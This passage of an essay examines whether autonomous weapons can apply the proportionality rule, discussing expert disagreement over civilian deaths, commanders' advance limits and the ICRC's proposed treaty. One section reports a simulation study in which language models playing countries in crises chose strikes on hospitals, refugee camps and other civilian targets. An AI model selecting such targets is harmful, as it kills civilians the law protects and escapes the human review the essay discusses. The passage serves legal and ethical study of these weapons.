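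The label given to a strike can depend on who is on the panel, even when the target and the residents are the same. Suppose 80 percent of hawkish officers and 30 percent of dovish ones would approve a particular strike. A panel of 70 hawks and 30 doves would approve it by 65 votes to 35 (70 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.3 = 65). With 30 hawks and 70 doves, only 45 would approve (30 × 0.8 + 70 × 0.3 = 45), so the majority would call the harm excessive.

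More recent studies found a similar divide among ordinary people. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) reports six studies led by the psychologist Julia Elad-Strenger, with thousands of participants in Israel and the United States. Most of the studies asked how many unintended civilian deaths would be acceptable in a strike on a military headquarters. People on the right accepted more than people on the left, even when the countries were imaginary and participants judged as neutral observers. In one study, showing participants data about their own political group's views changed what they thought the group believed but not their own answers. If experts are similar, telling labellers what their colleagues think will not reduce their disagreement much.

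### A perfect copy of a divided panel

Suppose ten officers consider the radar vehicle at the kerb, where a strike would probably kill four residents. Six would strike, and four think the harm would be excessive. The engineer records the majority view as the correct answer, and the program learns to reproduce it. It then scores 100 percent in tests on cases like this one, even though four in ten officers disagree with its answer.

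Another army asks its own ten officers, who split four to six. Its program learns to hold fire and also scores 100 percent. The two weapons would do opposite things at the same building, and neither test result would show which was right. Accuracy measures how well a program predicts its labels, and here people disagree about what the labels should be.

Copying the majority also changes how many strikes an army carries out. If officers favored striking by six to four in each of 1,000 cases, and each case went to one officer chosen at random, the army would carry out about 600 strikes. The program would carry out all 1,000. With four expected deaths per strike, the expected total would rise from about 2,400 to 4,000. If officers opposed striking by six to four, the program would refuse all 1,000 strikes, while officers chosen at random would have carried out about 400.

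A long series of borderline strikes may raise a legal problem even if no single strike does. In the Kupreškić case in 2000, judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together violate international law. The committee reviewing NATO's campaign found this hard to apply, and denied that lawful attacks could become a crime simply by accumulating. But a program that carried out every six-to-four case would create the kind of pattern the judges were worried about.

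The engineer could have the program strike in a randomly chosen 60 percent of such cases. That would reproduce the officers' overall rate, but it would leave the residents' lives to chance, as MacIntosh's random judge would.

The program could make better use of the disagreement by predicting how many officers would approve and holding fire unless nearly all would. This is close to Haque's standard for doubtful attacks. The experiment gives some idea of how much stricter the limits would be. Half of the academics who named a number would allow 125 deaths for the headquarters and 50 for the airbase. Requiring approval from three quarters of them would lower the limits to 50 and 15.

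Someone would still have to choose between three quarters, nine tenths or some other share. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman point out that holding fire in doubtful cases can also have a moral downside, for instance by leaving an army's own civilians exposed to attack. They suggest that states might accept this downside in conflicts that do not threaten their existence, but rely on their best judgment in wars that do. A program could apply either policy if a person specified the kind of war.

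### Language models in simulated wars

Large language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including plenty about war, but from few or none of the labelled decisions that a targeting program would need. In October 2025, Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones* tested what such models do when they can choose targets. It used 30 simulated crises each for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

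One model played all six anonymous countries in a crisis for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to launching air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on objects with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations.

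| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one sixth | 14.77 |

The choice of model mattered more than the region. LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini-2.5, but 30 simulations were too few to clearly distinguish GPT-4o's rate from either of theirs. All three models sometimes chose strikes that the principle of distinction plainly forbids, which is a good reason not to let any of them select targets unsupervised.

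In each simulation, six countries could each take up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total. A program that chose all 252 at random would hit about 42 civilian targets (252 × 5/30), so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided civilian targets. Drinkall acknowledges that making half the available actions strikes may have encouraged aggression. There were also no human players for comparison.

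The experiment also tests distinction better than proportionality. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty figure, based on the average of three past attacks. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average therefore rose during the simulations because the models moved on to deadlier types of target. The rise does not show that they accepted more harm for the same military advantage, which the study did not measure. Strikes on military targets had no casualty figure, so a model could bomb an airbase on the edge of a town without affecting its score.

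Other tests are narrower. Drinkall describes a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. The multiple-choice questions in *ARMOR 2025* test whether a model knows the law. A model could pass both tests and still judge the radar case poorly, because the order there is not obviously unlawful and the officers who know the law disagree.

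These results don't carry over directly to real attacks. The simulated countries had no live sensor data, no uncertain reports and no commander reviewing their choices. Newer models have replaced the three Drinkall tested and might do better or worse. Armies may also use specially trained versions, such as Defense LLaMA, which Scale AI adapted from a Meta model for military planning. Drinkall thinks the faults of the public models could plausibly survive such training, but did not test this. An army would have to repeat the experiment with its own system, and include officers to find out how often people would choose the same strikes.

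### Two lessons from the disagreement

If experts cannot agree on the right answers, nobody can grade a machine's answers in close cases. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told CFHU, a Canadian organisation that supports the Hebrew University, that the researchers had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. Zurek and colleagues left the same kind of number, *p*, open. Training a program on experts' answers does not reveal a correct value, because the result depends on which experts the engineers asked and how they combined the answers.

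An army can still test a program against the extreme cases on which experts agree, and reject it if it fails. It can also use the other checks from the experiment, by making the target less valuable to see whether the program allows fewer deaths, or by adding an irrelevant number to see whether its answer changes. These checks would expose many bad programs, but they can't show that a program is good. A program that always allowed 10,000 deaths for a headquarters and 1,000 for an airbase would respond to the target's value and ignore distractions. Statman and colleagues similarly point out that experts who all agreed could all be mistaken.

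The same disagreement weakens the argument against autonomous weapons that human judgment protects civilians. If one officer would accept 20 deaths to destroy an airbase and another would accept 100, the people living beside it cannot count on much protection. Woodcock expects reasonable commanders to differ within a range their profession would recognise, but a range this wide rules out few decisions. Software would at least provide the consistency that Winter wants.

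That is an advantage only if the uniform limit is a good one. A program trained on permissive officers would apply their view everywhere, whereas in an army of people some officers would refuse attacks that others would approve. Because the program learns from people who disagree, it can be more consistent than they are but not more reliable in judging what is excessive. The experiment weakens the case for leaving close decisions to individual officers, but it does not show that a machine trained on their decisions would protect civilians better.

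The Israeli legal scholar Amichai Cohen, who also replied to the study, thinks it focuses on the wrong source of protection for civilians. He argues that the law left "excessive" vague on purpose and protects civilians mainly by requiring care. Besides gathering information and minimising harm, a commander must warn civilians unless this would undermine the attack, leave the decision to whoever knows most about its effects, and investigate afterwards. Cohen says that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of breaking the proportionality rule, the attackers had not taken all the precautions, and that no conviction has rested on the number of deaths alone.

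Cohen's approach doesn't make the weighing any less uncertain, and an officer could take every precaution and still order an excessive strike. But precautions leave evidence that people can examine without first agreeing on how many lives a radar is worth. An investigator could check whether an officer looked at the apartment block again before firing, and could use a munition's records to check whether it did the same.

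## If the machine strikes as a good commander would, is anything missing?

Suppose engineers overcome all these difficulties and build a munition that decides exactly as a good commander would, even when the radar crew are pulling residents out of a burning flat. Nobody could then object that the munition makes worse decisions than a person.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that even if machines decided as well as people do, they would not do so for the right reasons. This objection is separate from their argument about codifiability, which was about whether a machine could exercise moral judgment at all.

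### A soldier who does not care

The argument relies on people's reactions to certain soldiers. One is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in killing but never sees the harm he does as a reason to hold back. Even if he followed his orders and attacked only lawful targets, most people would be uneasy about sending him to war. Another is a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, though he too stays within the law. Since Augustine, just war theorists have asked whether those who fight have the right intention, and both men lack it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think an autonomous weapon would be like the sociopath.

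A munition that holds fire because its software has counted the residents does so for the right reason in the same loose sense that a smoke alarm sounds because there is smoke. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a stricter sense in mind, and they deny that a machine could act for a reason on either of two philosophical accounts. On the first, someone acts for a reason only if they believe that it counts in favour of the act. On the second, the reason must stand out to them when they think about the act.

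The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so useful ones should be able to respond appropriately when people blame them. A munition that attacked less readily after its commander criticised a strike would be responding to a moral complaint, although Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that it had only adjusted its settings.

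Armies already include some sociopaths, because recruiters fail to notice them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser see a moral difference between expecting a few to get in and deliberately sending large numbers of them to fight. Deploying autonomous weapons would be more like the second.

They treat their objection as one reason against using such weapons, which other reasons can outweigh, for instance if the weapons make significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accept an awkward consequence for landmines. Their objection does not apply to an ordinary mine, which explodes under anyone who steps on it, but it does apply to a mine that could recognise and spare civilians, because that mine would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons. They agree that the mine that spares civilians would be better at distinguishing them from soldiers. A family living beside the minefield would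 surely want that mine, which suggests that the objection has little weight when lives are at stake.

### The reasons of the people who send it

One reply is that only the reasons of the people who designed and sent the weapon matter. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that the objection to a weapon's lack of good reasons depends on an incoherent picture, in which the weapon makes genuine decisions but is not morally responsible for them. If the weapon doesn't really decide anything, its lack of good reasons matters no more than an artillery shell's.

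The opinion article *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us* supports this with a thought experiment. Programmers write their intentions into a weapon's software, but a group of people could carry out the same steps by hand. Because the procedure would be the same, it would be odd to say that the software had taken over a decision but the people had not.

In the radar case, the commander wants to protect her aircrew, and she programs the munition to spare the residents because she values their lives. These are good reasons, and the munition carries out her wishes much as a bank's standing order carries out a donor's wish to help a charity, without the donor having to think about the charity every month.

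But a standing order keeps paying after the charity has closed. The commander's reasons carry over to a strike only if she had that situation in mind, at least in general terms. If she never considered that the radar crew might be rescuing people, she had no reason for killing them during a rescue. The reply is weaker still for a trained program, because the people who labelled its examples may have had many different reasons, and perhaps none of them intended the pattern it learned.

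A related dispute concerns respect for enemy soldiers. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. He still finds something ethically wrong with it, because he thinks the weapons fail to express respect for the people they kill. A response with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom helped make the right-reasons argument, later wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to say why it should matter much whether a machine or a person kills a soldier.

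### Being spared or being weighed

The sociopath looks bad beside a soldier who cares about the people he might kill, but many real soldiers fall short of that. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) compares autonomous weapons with ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but might not. A weapon cannot act for the right reasons, but it also cannot kill out of hatred or revenge. The article concludes that the weapon is morally preferable in this respect, and that only an idealised army would be better.

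If a hateful soldier attacks exactly the same targets as a decent one, replacing him with a machine that has no hatred makes the people nearby no safer. If hatred leads him to attack more targets, removing it saves lives, but then the machine's advantage is that it makes better decisions.

Civilians also have a stronger claim to survive than to have someone think carefully before killing them. Suppose officers who agonise over every strike would kill 60 civilians in a district, and machines would kill 40 while achieving the same military results. An army that chose the officers because they act for better reasons would have to justify 20 extra deaths to the people at risk, few of whom would accept the justification.

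If both would kill 60, this argument gives no reason to prefer the machines, and the right-reasons objection might decide the matter. But the army's own soldiers would still have a stake in the choice. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that if a weapon at least matches the average legal compliance of systems that people operate, such as drones, a state should use it to protect its troops from unnecessary lethal, psychological and moral risks.

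For drone crews, who already sit far from the fighting, the benefit would be mainly psychological and moral. The legal scholar Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, cites a study of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in which 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 percent of troops returning from deployment. Someone who holds the judgment-based account might add that people who take killing seriously can be expected to feel some distress.

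### Calm machines and angry soldiers

Arkin hopes machines will do better than soldiers, and he gives several reasons to expect this. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It may have better sensors and combine information from more sources than a person can in the time available. It can also monitor the soldiers around it and report their violations, which might discourage them from committing any.

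Arkin also thinks robots could avoid some mistakes that people make under stress. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. He attributes this partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under pressure fit new information into what they already believe and ignore whatever contradicts it. Robots would also not feel the fear and anger that can lead soldiers to commit crimes.

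His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of the soldiers and marines surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Despite their ethics training, 28 percent of soldiers and 31 percent of marines had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to.

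These figures are good evidence that training alone does not make troops behave well. They are weak evidence about proportionality, because unnecessarily kicking a civilian is wrong whatever the military gain. An officer approving an air strike from a headquarters may also be calmer than an infantryman who has just lost a friend. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a robot would only have to perform better than the average soldier. It might do that and still be worse than a good commander with legal advisers and time to think.

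The survey also contains no information about robots. Arkin lists ways of thinking that lead people to kill civilians, from revenge to accepting their deaths as collateral damage, and writes that armed machines should have none of them. But any weapon that applies the proportionality rule must allow some collateral damage. Arkin's own governor selected a release position that might have killed the people in the taxi.

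Critics often reply that machines lack compassion. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of the Human in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that such criticism assumes an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and reasons well about it. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers that the criticism holds without this ideal. People designed the law of war with human abilities and limits in mind, so even if soldiers are flawed, it may not suit machines that have no idea what a life is worth.

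This is a reason to test whether the law works with machines, but it doesn't show that the law fails. If the munition makes the same strikes as a good commander would, the law protects the residents just as well. The machine's lack of understanding would matter to them mainly if it led to different strikes in untested situations.

Removing anger does not guarantee restraint either. Kalpouzos quotes Winston Churchill's account of British infantry shooting down Sudanese fighters in the nineteenth century until "the mere physical act became tedious". The soldiers Churchill describes were bored rather than enraged. *Crimes of Dispassion* cites the philosopher Günther Anders's fear that modern people could serve "like screws in a machine" in acts whose effects they cannot imagine. A calm machine would commit fewer crimes of rage, but the number of civilians it killed would depend on its targets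 and limits.

### An acceptable level of risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) try to specify how safe an autonomous weapon would have to be, starting with the example of a bridge. Engineers build bridges to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system must have given its cost, its value and the people its failure would endanger. They do not build them to survive every possible flood, because the money would do more good elsewhere. If a bridge that meets its tolerance level collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

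They think the same could be true of a weapon that attacked, say, one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. If that rate met a justified tolerance level, nobody would be to blame for those deaths, although they would still be tragic. Governments would have to set the level and test the weapons, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the weapons only in approved conditions. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths.

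Simpson and Müller set two conditions for a force that includes autonomous weapons. It must expose enemy civilians to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. They compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers benefit if it lowers their overall risk of drowning.

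One might object that the weapons unfairly shift risk from the attacker's soldiers to enemy civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. In a population of 20 million, everyone starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 people are expected to die. A government could choose among these policies:

| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
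| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than before, for the sake of everyone else. Policy G is unequal too, but it reduces everybody's risk. Simpson and Müller think good autonomous weapons would be like G, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and enemy civilians would face less than they do now.

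But civilians may not all benefit. Suppose we expect a human force to kill 20 of a district's 10,000 civilians, including two of the 1,000 who wear overalls to work. An autonomous weapon that mistakes overalls for uniforms might kill five of those 1,000 and five of everyone else. Expected deaths would fall from 20 to 10, but the risk to people in overalls would be 2.5 times as high. That resembles policy F. Since Simpson and Müller want precautions that can be justified to each person, a lower average risk should not satisfy them.

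Their conditions are also easier to check for mistaken identity than for proportionality. Investigators can often establish that a weapon shot at a civilian, but experts disagree widely about which strikes are excessive. Counting all civilian deaths instead would make a weapon that hardly ever fired look excellent, so a fair comparison would also have to include what each force achieved.

Simpson and Müller call it a "deep and difficult question" whether *r2* would be lower than *r1*. They cite Arkin, who thinks it probably would be, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thinks it would not. Studies of remotely operated drones also disagree about whether they have reduced civilian casualties. Simpson and Müller expect some autonomous weapons to pass anyway, especially under water, in space and in nearly uninhabited areas. They also suggest using autonomous weapons against armoured vehicles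 crossing a border. If the enemy protected the vehicles with human shields, the weapons would need to calculate proportionality, but Simpson and Müller don't regard this as a serious obstacle.

None of this evidence comes from testing officers and an autonomous weapon on the same proportionality decisions. Past predictions are a reason for caution. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, expected an automated battlefield within ten years. American forces were then using sensors hidden along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos to detect body heat and the smell of urine, and feeding the signals into a system for directing air strikes. Kalpouzos calls that operation a complete failure.

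### Does Article 57 require someone to deliberate?

Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Suppose two commanders have the same information and order the same strike on the radar vehicle, expecting four deaths, a harm that a reasonable commander could accept. The first spends an hour weighing the residents' lives against the raid. The second follows the recommendation of a program she knows to be reliable and never thinks about the residents. Both have respected the proportionality rule if deliberation is only a means to proportionate attacks, but the second has broken it if deliberation is part of what the rule requires.

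Much of the law's wording suggests that deliberation is only a means of avoiding excessive harm. Planners must refrain from attacks that may be expected to cause such harm, and neither commander launched one. A court can also apply the reasonable-commander test without knowing whether the real commander thought about the harm. The accused's own value judgment matters for the war crime, but only in deciding whether a court may punish someone. The duty to cancel an attack when excessive harm becomes apparent does not specify who must notice the harm, so a munition that detected a school bus and turned away could fulfill the duty's purpose.

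A lawful result is not always enough. A commander who bombs a building without checking it has broken the duty to verify targets, even if the building turns out to be full of enemy soldiers. One could argue by analogy that a commander must also weigh the harm, whatever the result, though the analogy is incomplete because verifying a target means getting information, which a machine may do better than a person.

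Kalpouzos cites two lawyers who reason in this way. Marco Sassòli argues that if autonomous weapons become better at taking precautions, commanders may be obliged to use them. William Boothby told a meeting of states in 2015 that banning autonomous weapons for their present faults would be a mistake, since the technology might one day make compliance more reliable. Lieblich and Benvenisti, by contrast, hold that deciding without proper discretion is a wrong in itself. Sassòli's view could therefore oblige commanders to use a highly accurate weapon that Lieblich and Benvenisti would consider unlawful.

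The text of Article 57 supports something in between. It requires some human thought, at least about the weapon and the place where it will operate, but it doesn't clearly require a person to weigh the lives at stake in each strike. Wood is right that the law regulates how people use weapons, so a person must decide to attack and take care in doing so. The second commander complied only because she knew the program was reliable in cases like this one. If she had never asked how it estimated deaths or where it made mistakes, she would have had no basis for expecting acceptable harm.

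### Kalpouzos on judgment and code

Kalpouzos thinks lawyers should stop concentrating on whether weapons are compatible with the rules, because that approach treats the law as a list of steps and leaves lawyers waiting for engineers to build a machine that can follow them. He defends a law of war that nobody can reduce to an algorithm, because applying it takes emotion, imagination and what he calls situated judgment, which is the judgment of people who belong to a society and face the decision themselves, in circumstances that nobody could fully determine beforehand.

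Kalpouzos's title refers to armies using technology to rise above both their enemies and themselves. They rise above their enemies by killing from a safe distance, as with air power over colonies and later with drones. They try to rise above themselves by removing human weakness from their decisions, which is what Arkin hopes robots will do. Kalpouzos thinks both reduce the role of human judgment.

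Kalpouzos bases his claim that no code could replace this judgment mainly on the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising artificial intelligence in the 1960s. Dreyfus argued that people understand situations through their bodies, needs and upbringing, and that nobody could write all of this down for a computer. Kalpouzos illustrates the problem with a Jorge Luis Borges story about mapmakers who draw a useless map as large as their empire. He extends the criticism to systems that learn from data, which he says mimic thinking, and concludes that artificial intelligence can never succeed.

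As part of this argument, Kalpouzos wrote that artificial intelligence had so far failed at anything beyond reproducing mechanical tasks, which is hard to maintain now that language models write complex software. The argument also cannot show what is missing from a munition that makes the same strikes as a good commander. If Dreyfus was right, such a munition may be impossible, but then the objection is that real machines would make different decisions from a good commander.

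Kalpouzos has another argument that does not depend on what machines can do. The computer scientist John McCarthy once asked, "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" His colleague Joseph Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity", because he thought machines should not make some decisions. Kalpouzos similarly wants people to take responsibility for the rules that govern their violence, by interpreting and applying those rules themselves. He means more by responsibility than having someone to punish. On this view, an army that left every proportionality decision to a weapon would have given up that responsibility, even if the weapon never killed anyone it should have spared.

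People could also take responsibility by setting the munition's limits, reviewing its strikes and changing the limits when they disagreed with the results. Kalpouzos would probably find this insufficient, because he thinks people have to judge in the situation itself. But he does not say how many decisions they must make, or how many additional civilian deaths would be too many to justify having people make them.

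He is also sceptical of the usual remedies. He doubts that states will agree to ban autonomous weapons, and thinks that keeping a human "in the loop" can hide how much of the judgment has already passed to software. Suppose an officer sees a score of 15 on a screen, has 20 seconds to object and approves every strike the program recommends. She signs each order without giving any thought to the residents.

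## Can commanders make the judgment in advance and leave the machine to keep within it?

An officer with 20 seconds to approve a strike has too little time to weigh the lives at risk. Her army could instead ask for her judgment the evening before, when she has her staff, the battle plan and several hours. She would decide how much civilian harm a target justified, and set the area and time limit for the weapon's search. On finding the target, the weapon would estimate the harm and strike only if the estimate was within her limit.

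Zając made a detailed case for dividing the work this way in 2023. He accepted that no software short of human intelligence could judge whether harm is excessive. But he argued that we should ask whether people can sometimes make that judgment for the weapon beforehand, rather than whether the weapon could make it, because its programmers and commanders make the decisions.

Zając's argument depends on separating the three steps of the test. Different people can carry them out, as already happens when a general relies on an analyst's casualty estimate. Zając thinks software could estimate the harm at least as well as analysts do. People would still assess the military advantage and decide what harm would be excessive, but he thinks they can sometimes do so hours or even days before a strike without judging any worse.

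### Three ways to judge beforehand

Zając proposes three methods:

1. Use autonomous weapons only where no civilians are at risk.
2. Send them against a particular target after a commander has decided how much harm a strike on it would justify.
3. Assign an acceptable level of harm in advance to each type of equipment, such as tanks or air-defence vehicles.

Keeping the weapons away from civilians removes the need for a proportionality judgment. An attack needs one only if it could harm civilians or their property and no precaution can rule that out. Zając expects almost all targets in the air to be unproblematic, as well as most at sea and some on land, such as those in deserts, jungles and fortified zones. A commander could also mark out an area and a period in which she knew civilians would be absent.

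Because an autonomous weapon need not survive, it might also take precautions that few armies would ask of a crew, such as letting the enemy shoot first or sacrificing itself to spare bystanders. Amoroso objects that such cautious rules would leave armies with a "pointlessly expensive piece of weaponry". Zając replies that weapons kept away from civilians would still transform air and naval warfare. The same aircraft could carry a pilot on complex ground attacks and fly itself where there are no civilians.

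This is the safest of the methods, but someone still has to establish that the area is empty. Civilians may be present even over the sea, as they were on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. In the case of the radar vehicle at the kerb, the method can only forbid the strike.

Having a commander judge strikes in advance is closer to what armies do now. A general who plans an attack on an enemy headquarters knows what its loss would do to the enemy, while the pilot who drops the bomb may know little more than the location and how much harm is permitted. Zając quotes another writer on autonomous weapons, Homayounnejad, who argues that junior personnel should therefore not halt such an attack on their own initiative unless the civilian harm would be extreme. If the pilot's job is to keep to a limit that someone else has set, Zając sees no moral difference in giving that job to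 a machine. The machine might even do it with less bias, since a pilot who wants the attack to go ahead may persuade himself that fewer people are in danger.

Zając gives each of these judgments an "expiry date" that depends on the target. A railway line that supplies the front will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a house at the centre of the enemy's defences may stop mattering within an hour. A pilot usually carries out such a strike within hours of receiving the order, or perhaps within a day, and Zając would set a similar time limit for the weapon.

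If the situation changes sooner and nobody can reach the weapon, it may carry out a disproportionate strike. Zając compares this with pilots and submarine crews who lose contact and follow outdated orders, and thinks the strike would be no more criminal than their actions. The comparison is fair with regard to blame. But unlike the weapon, a pilot out of contact can still question whether her orders make sense, which is a reason to give the weapon narrower instructions or a shorter period.

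### A price tag for each type of target

The last method is for wars in which each side tries to wear down the other's forces. A weapon searches a sector for any tank, artillery piece or air-defence vehicle, so nobody has considered the particular vehicle it will find. If the weapon has a radio link, Zając would have it send its harm estimate to a commander, who would decide. A link too weak for remote control might still be able to carry the estimate.

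Without a link, the weapon would have to rely on what critics call a price tag. Commanders and their staff would decide how many civilian deaths were acceptable for destroying, say, a tank in that sector, and revise the figure every few days. The figure would reflect only the advantage an army gains by destroying such a tank almost anywhere, that of leaving the enemy with one tank fewer. The weapon would count any further advantage as zero. Zając therefore expects it to hold fire more often than a crew who could see what the tank was doing.

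In the radar case, suppose that destroying any enemy radar is worth 10 points, that destroying this one before tonight's raid is worth 60, and that the army requires at least 10 points for each expected death. A munition programmed with the general value of 10 points could strike only if at most one death was expected, whereas the commander would accept up to six for tonight's raid. The munition would not carry out a strike at the kerb expected to kill four residents, although the commander would have ordered it. It would not carry out the same strike after the raid either, when four deaths would be too many by her own standard. The general value doesn't go out of date when the raid ends, because it never included the value of the raid.

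Even this minimum value can be wrong. Destroying a tank gains little if its crew are about to surrender, and a weapon may not recognise that a crew have abandoned their tank. Zając thinks the commander must allow for such mistakes. If one in five of the radars that match the target profile is a worthless wreck, the average gain falls from 10 points to 8, which is no longer enough to permit even one expected death.

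The legal scholar Markus Wagner objects that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar at a particular moment will be worth. Zając agrees that this is impossible outside the context of a particular war, but thinks a commander can often do it an hour or several hours before the attack. He points out that artillery shells and torpedoes also hit their targets some time after they are fired. This shows that some delay is acceptable, but a shell lands within minutes, so the comparison is little help in deciding whether a commander may make the judgment ten hours ahead.

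Amoroso fears that price tags would trivialise proportionality by reducing it to counting. He quotes Louise Doswald-Beck, who wrote that nobody can state that a factory "is worth x civilians". Zając accepts that nobody can defend a figure as exact as 241, but he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one usually is not. If they could not agree even on that, commanders and courts could not apply the rule. His reply supports very low price tags, but it gives no reason to set one at 5 rather than 15, where competent officers may well disagree.

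Amoroso also doubts that a limit set in advance allows a careful estimate of the harm, including who would die and what would follow from damage to essential services. He thinks some civilians, such as children, should count for more. Zając rejects any such ranking because he fears it would make other civilians seem more acceptable as victims. As for essential services, staffs already have to tell pilots which buildings are water plants, and Zając expects software to look this up faster and more reliably.

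Zając answers the complaint that following a formula is inhuman by pointing out that medicine often does so. Few people would have wanted each local doctor to decide by intuition who got a COVID vaccine first. This is a good argument for working out hard choices carefully in advance. But a vaccine formula shares out a benefit among the people it is meant to serve, while people living beside a radar can only lose from the price tag. Zając limits price tags to routine tactical decisions and would have people judge each targeted strike individually. He also says tests would have to prove the weapons reliable before an army could use them.

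### What the commander must know when she activates the weapon

The ICRC also thinks that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that with an autonomous weapon they can do so only until they activate it, since by definition nobody intervenes after that. The ICRC compares this with the 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks when a soldier lays a mine rather than when it explodes.

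In the ICRC's view, the commander's duty to be satisfied about every possible strike covers all reasonably foreseeable changes before the weapon strikes. The number of situations she must consider grows quickly with the area and time the weapon may search. Suppose a munition may search 20 streets for ten hours, the danger to residents differs by street and by hour, and the raid may be pending or over. She would have 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 situations to judge. If the munition may search only three streets, in the two hours before the raid, she has 3 × 2 = 6.

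The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that imposes tight limits on any autonomous weapon it does not ban:

- The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks.
- It may operate only for a limited time and in a limited area.
- It may make only a limited number of strikes.
- Armies may use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise it and switch it off in time. Otherwise it must destroy or disable itself.

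The limit on the number of strikes matters partly because each strike can change the military value of the next. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and those whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. It thinks weapons that use machine learning are likely to fall into the second group, which would rule out many munitions trained on officers' decisions.

Older treaties set similar limits. A 1907 convention required naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single object and to disable itself.

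The proposed treaty would leave Zając's first method almost unchanged. His price tags would have no use, since they are meant for places where civilians may die. It is less clear whether the treaty would cover strikes that a commander has already judged, because the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has defined.

The ICRC and Zając also disagree about what the commander owes civilians after activating the weapon. In the ICRC's view, orders given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because Article 57's duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. A feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not fulfil that duty by itself either. If a commander could feasibly use a weapon that someone can call off, and this would reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require her to choose it. The lack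 of a radio link on her munition would not by itself excuse a strike on a crowded street.

A post on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog derives some of the same limits from the reasonable-commander test, without a new treaty. It argues that a reasonable commander would not use an autonomous weapon without training in what it can do, and would not generally send one on a long, unsupervised mission into unknown territory. But it also argues that armies already use such weapons lawfully, and that the real question is how best to regulate them.

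### The raid is over and the street is full

Suppose the commander launches her munition at 02:00, two hours before a raid. She gives the radar 60 points, expects a strike at the kerb to kill four sleeping residents, and allows up to six deaths. The munition can stay in the air all morning, and it finds the vehicle at 10:00. By then the aircraft have returned and the street is full of shoppers. Nobody has planned another raid, so the radar is now worth 10 points, which would justify one death at most.

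The munition estimates the harm again before striking. It expects 15 deaths, which is above her limit of six, so it holds fire.

But suppose heavy rain has kept most people off the street, and the munition strikes because its estimate of three deaths is within her limit. The ratio of advantage to harm is 10 / 3, or about 3.3, far below the required 10. The munition has kept within the commander's limit and carried out a strike that she would have refused. Although its estimate of the harm was current, her limit was based on an estimate of the advantage that was eight hours old.

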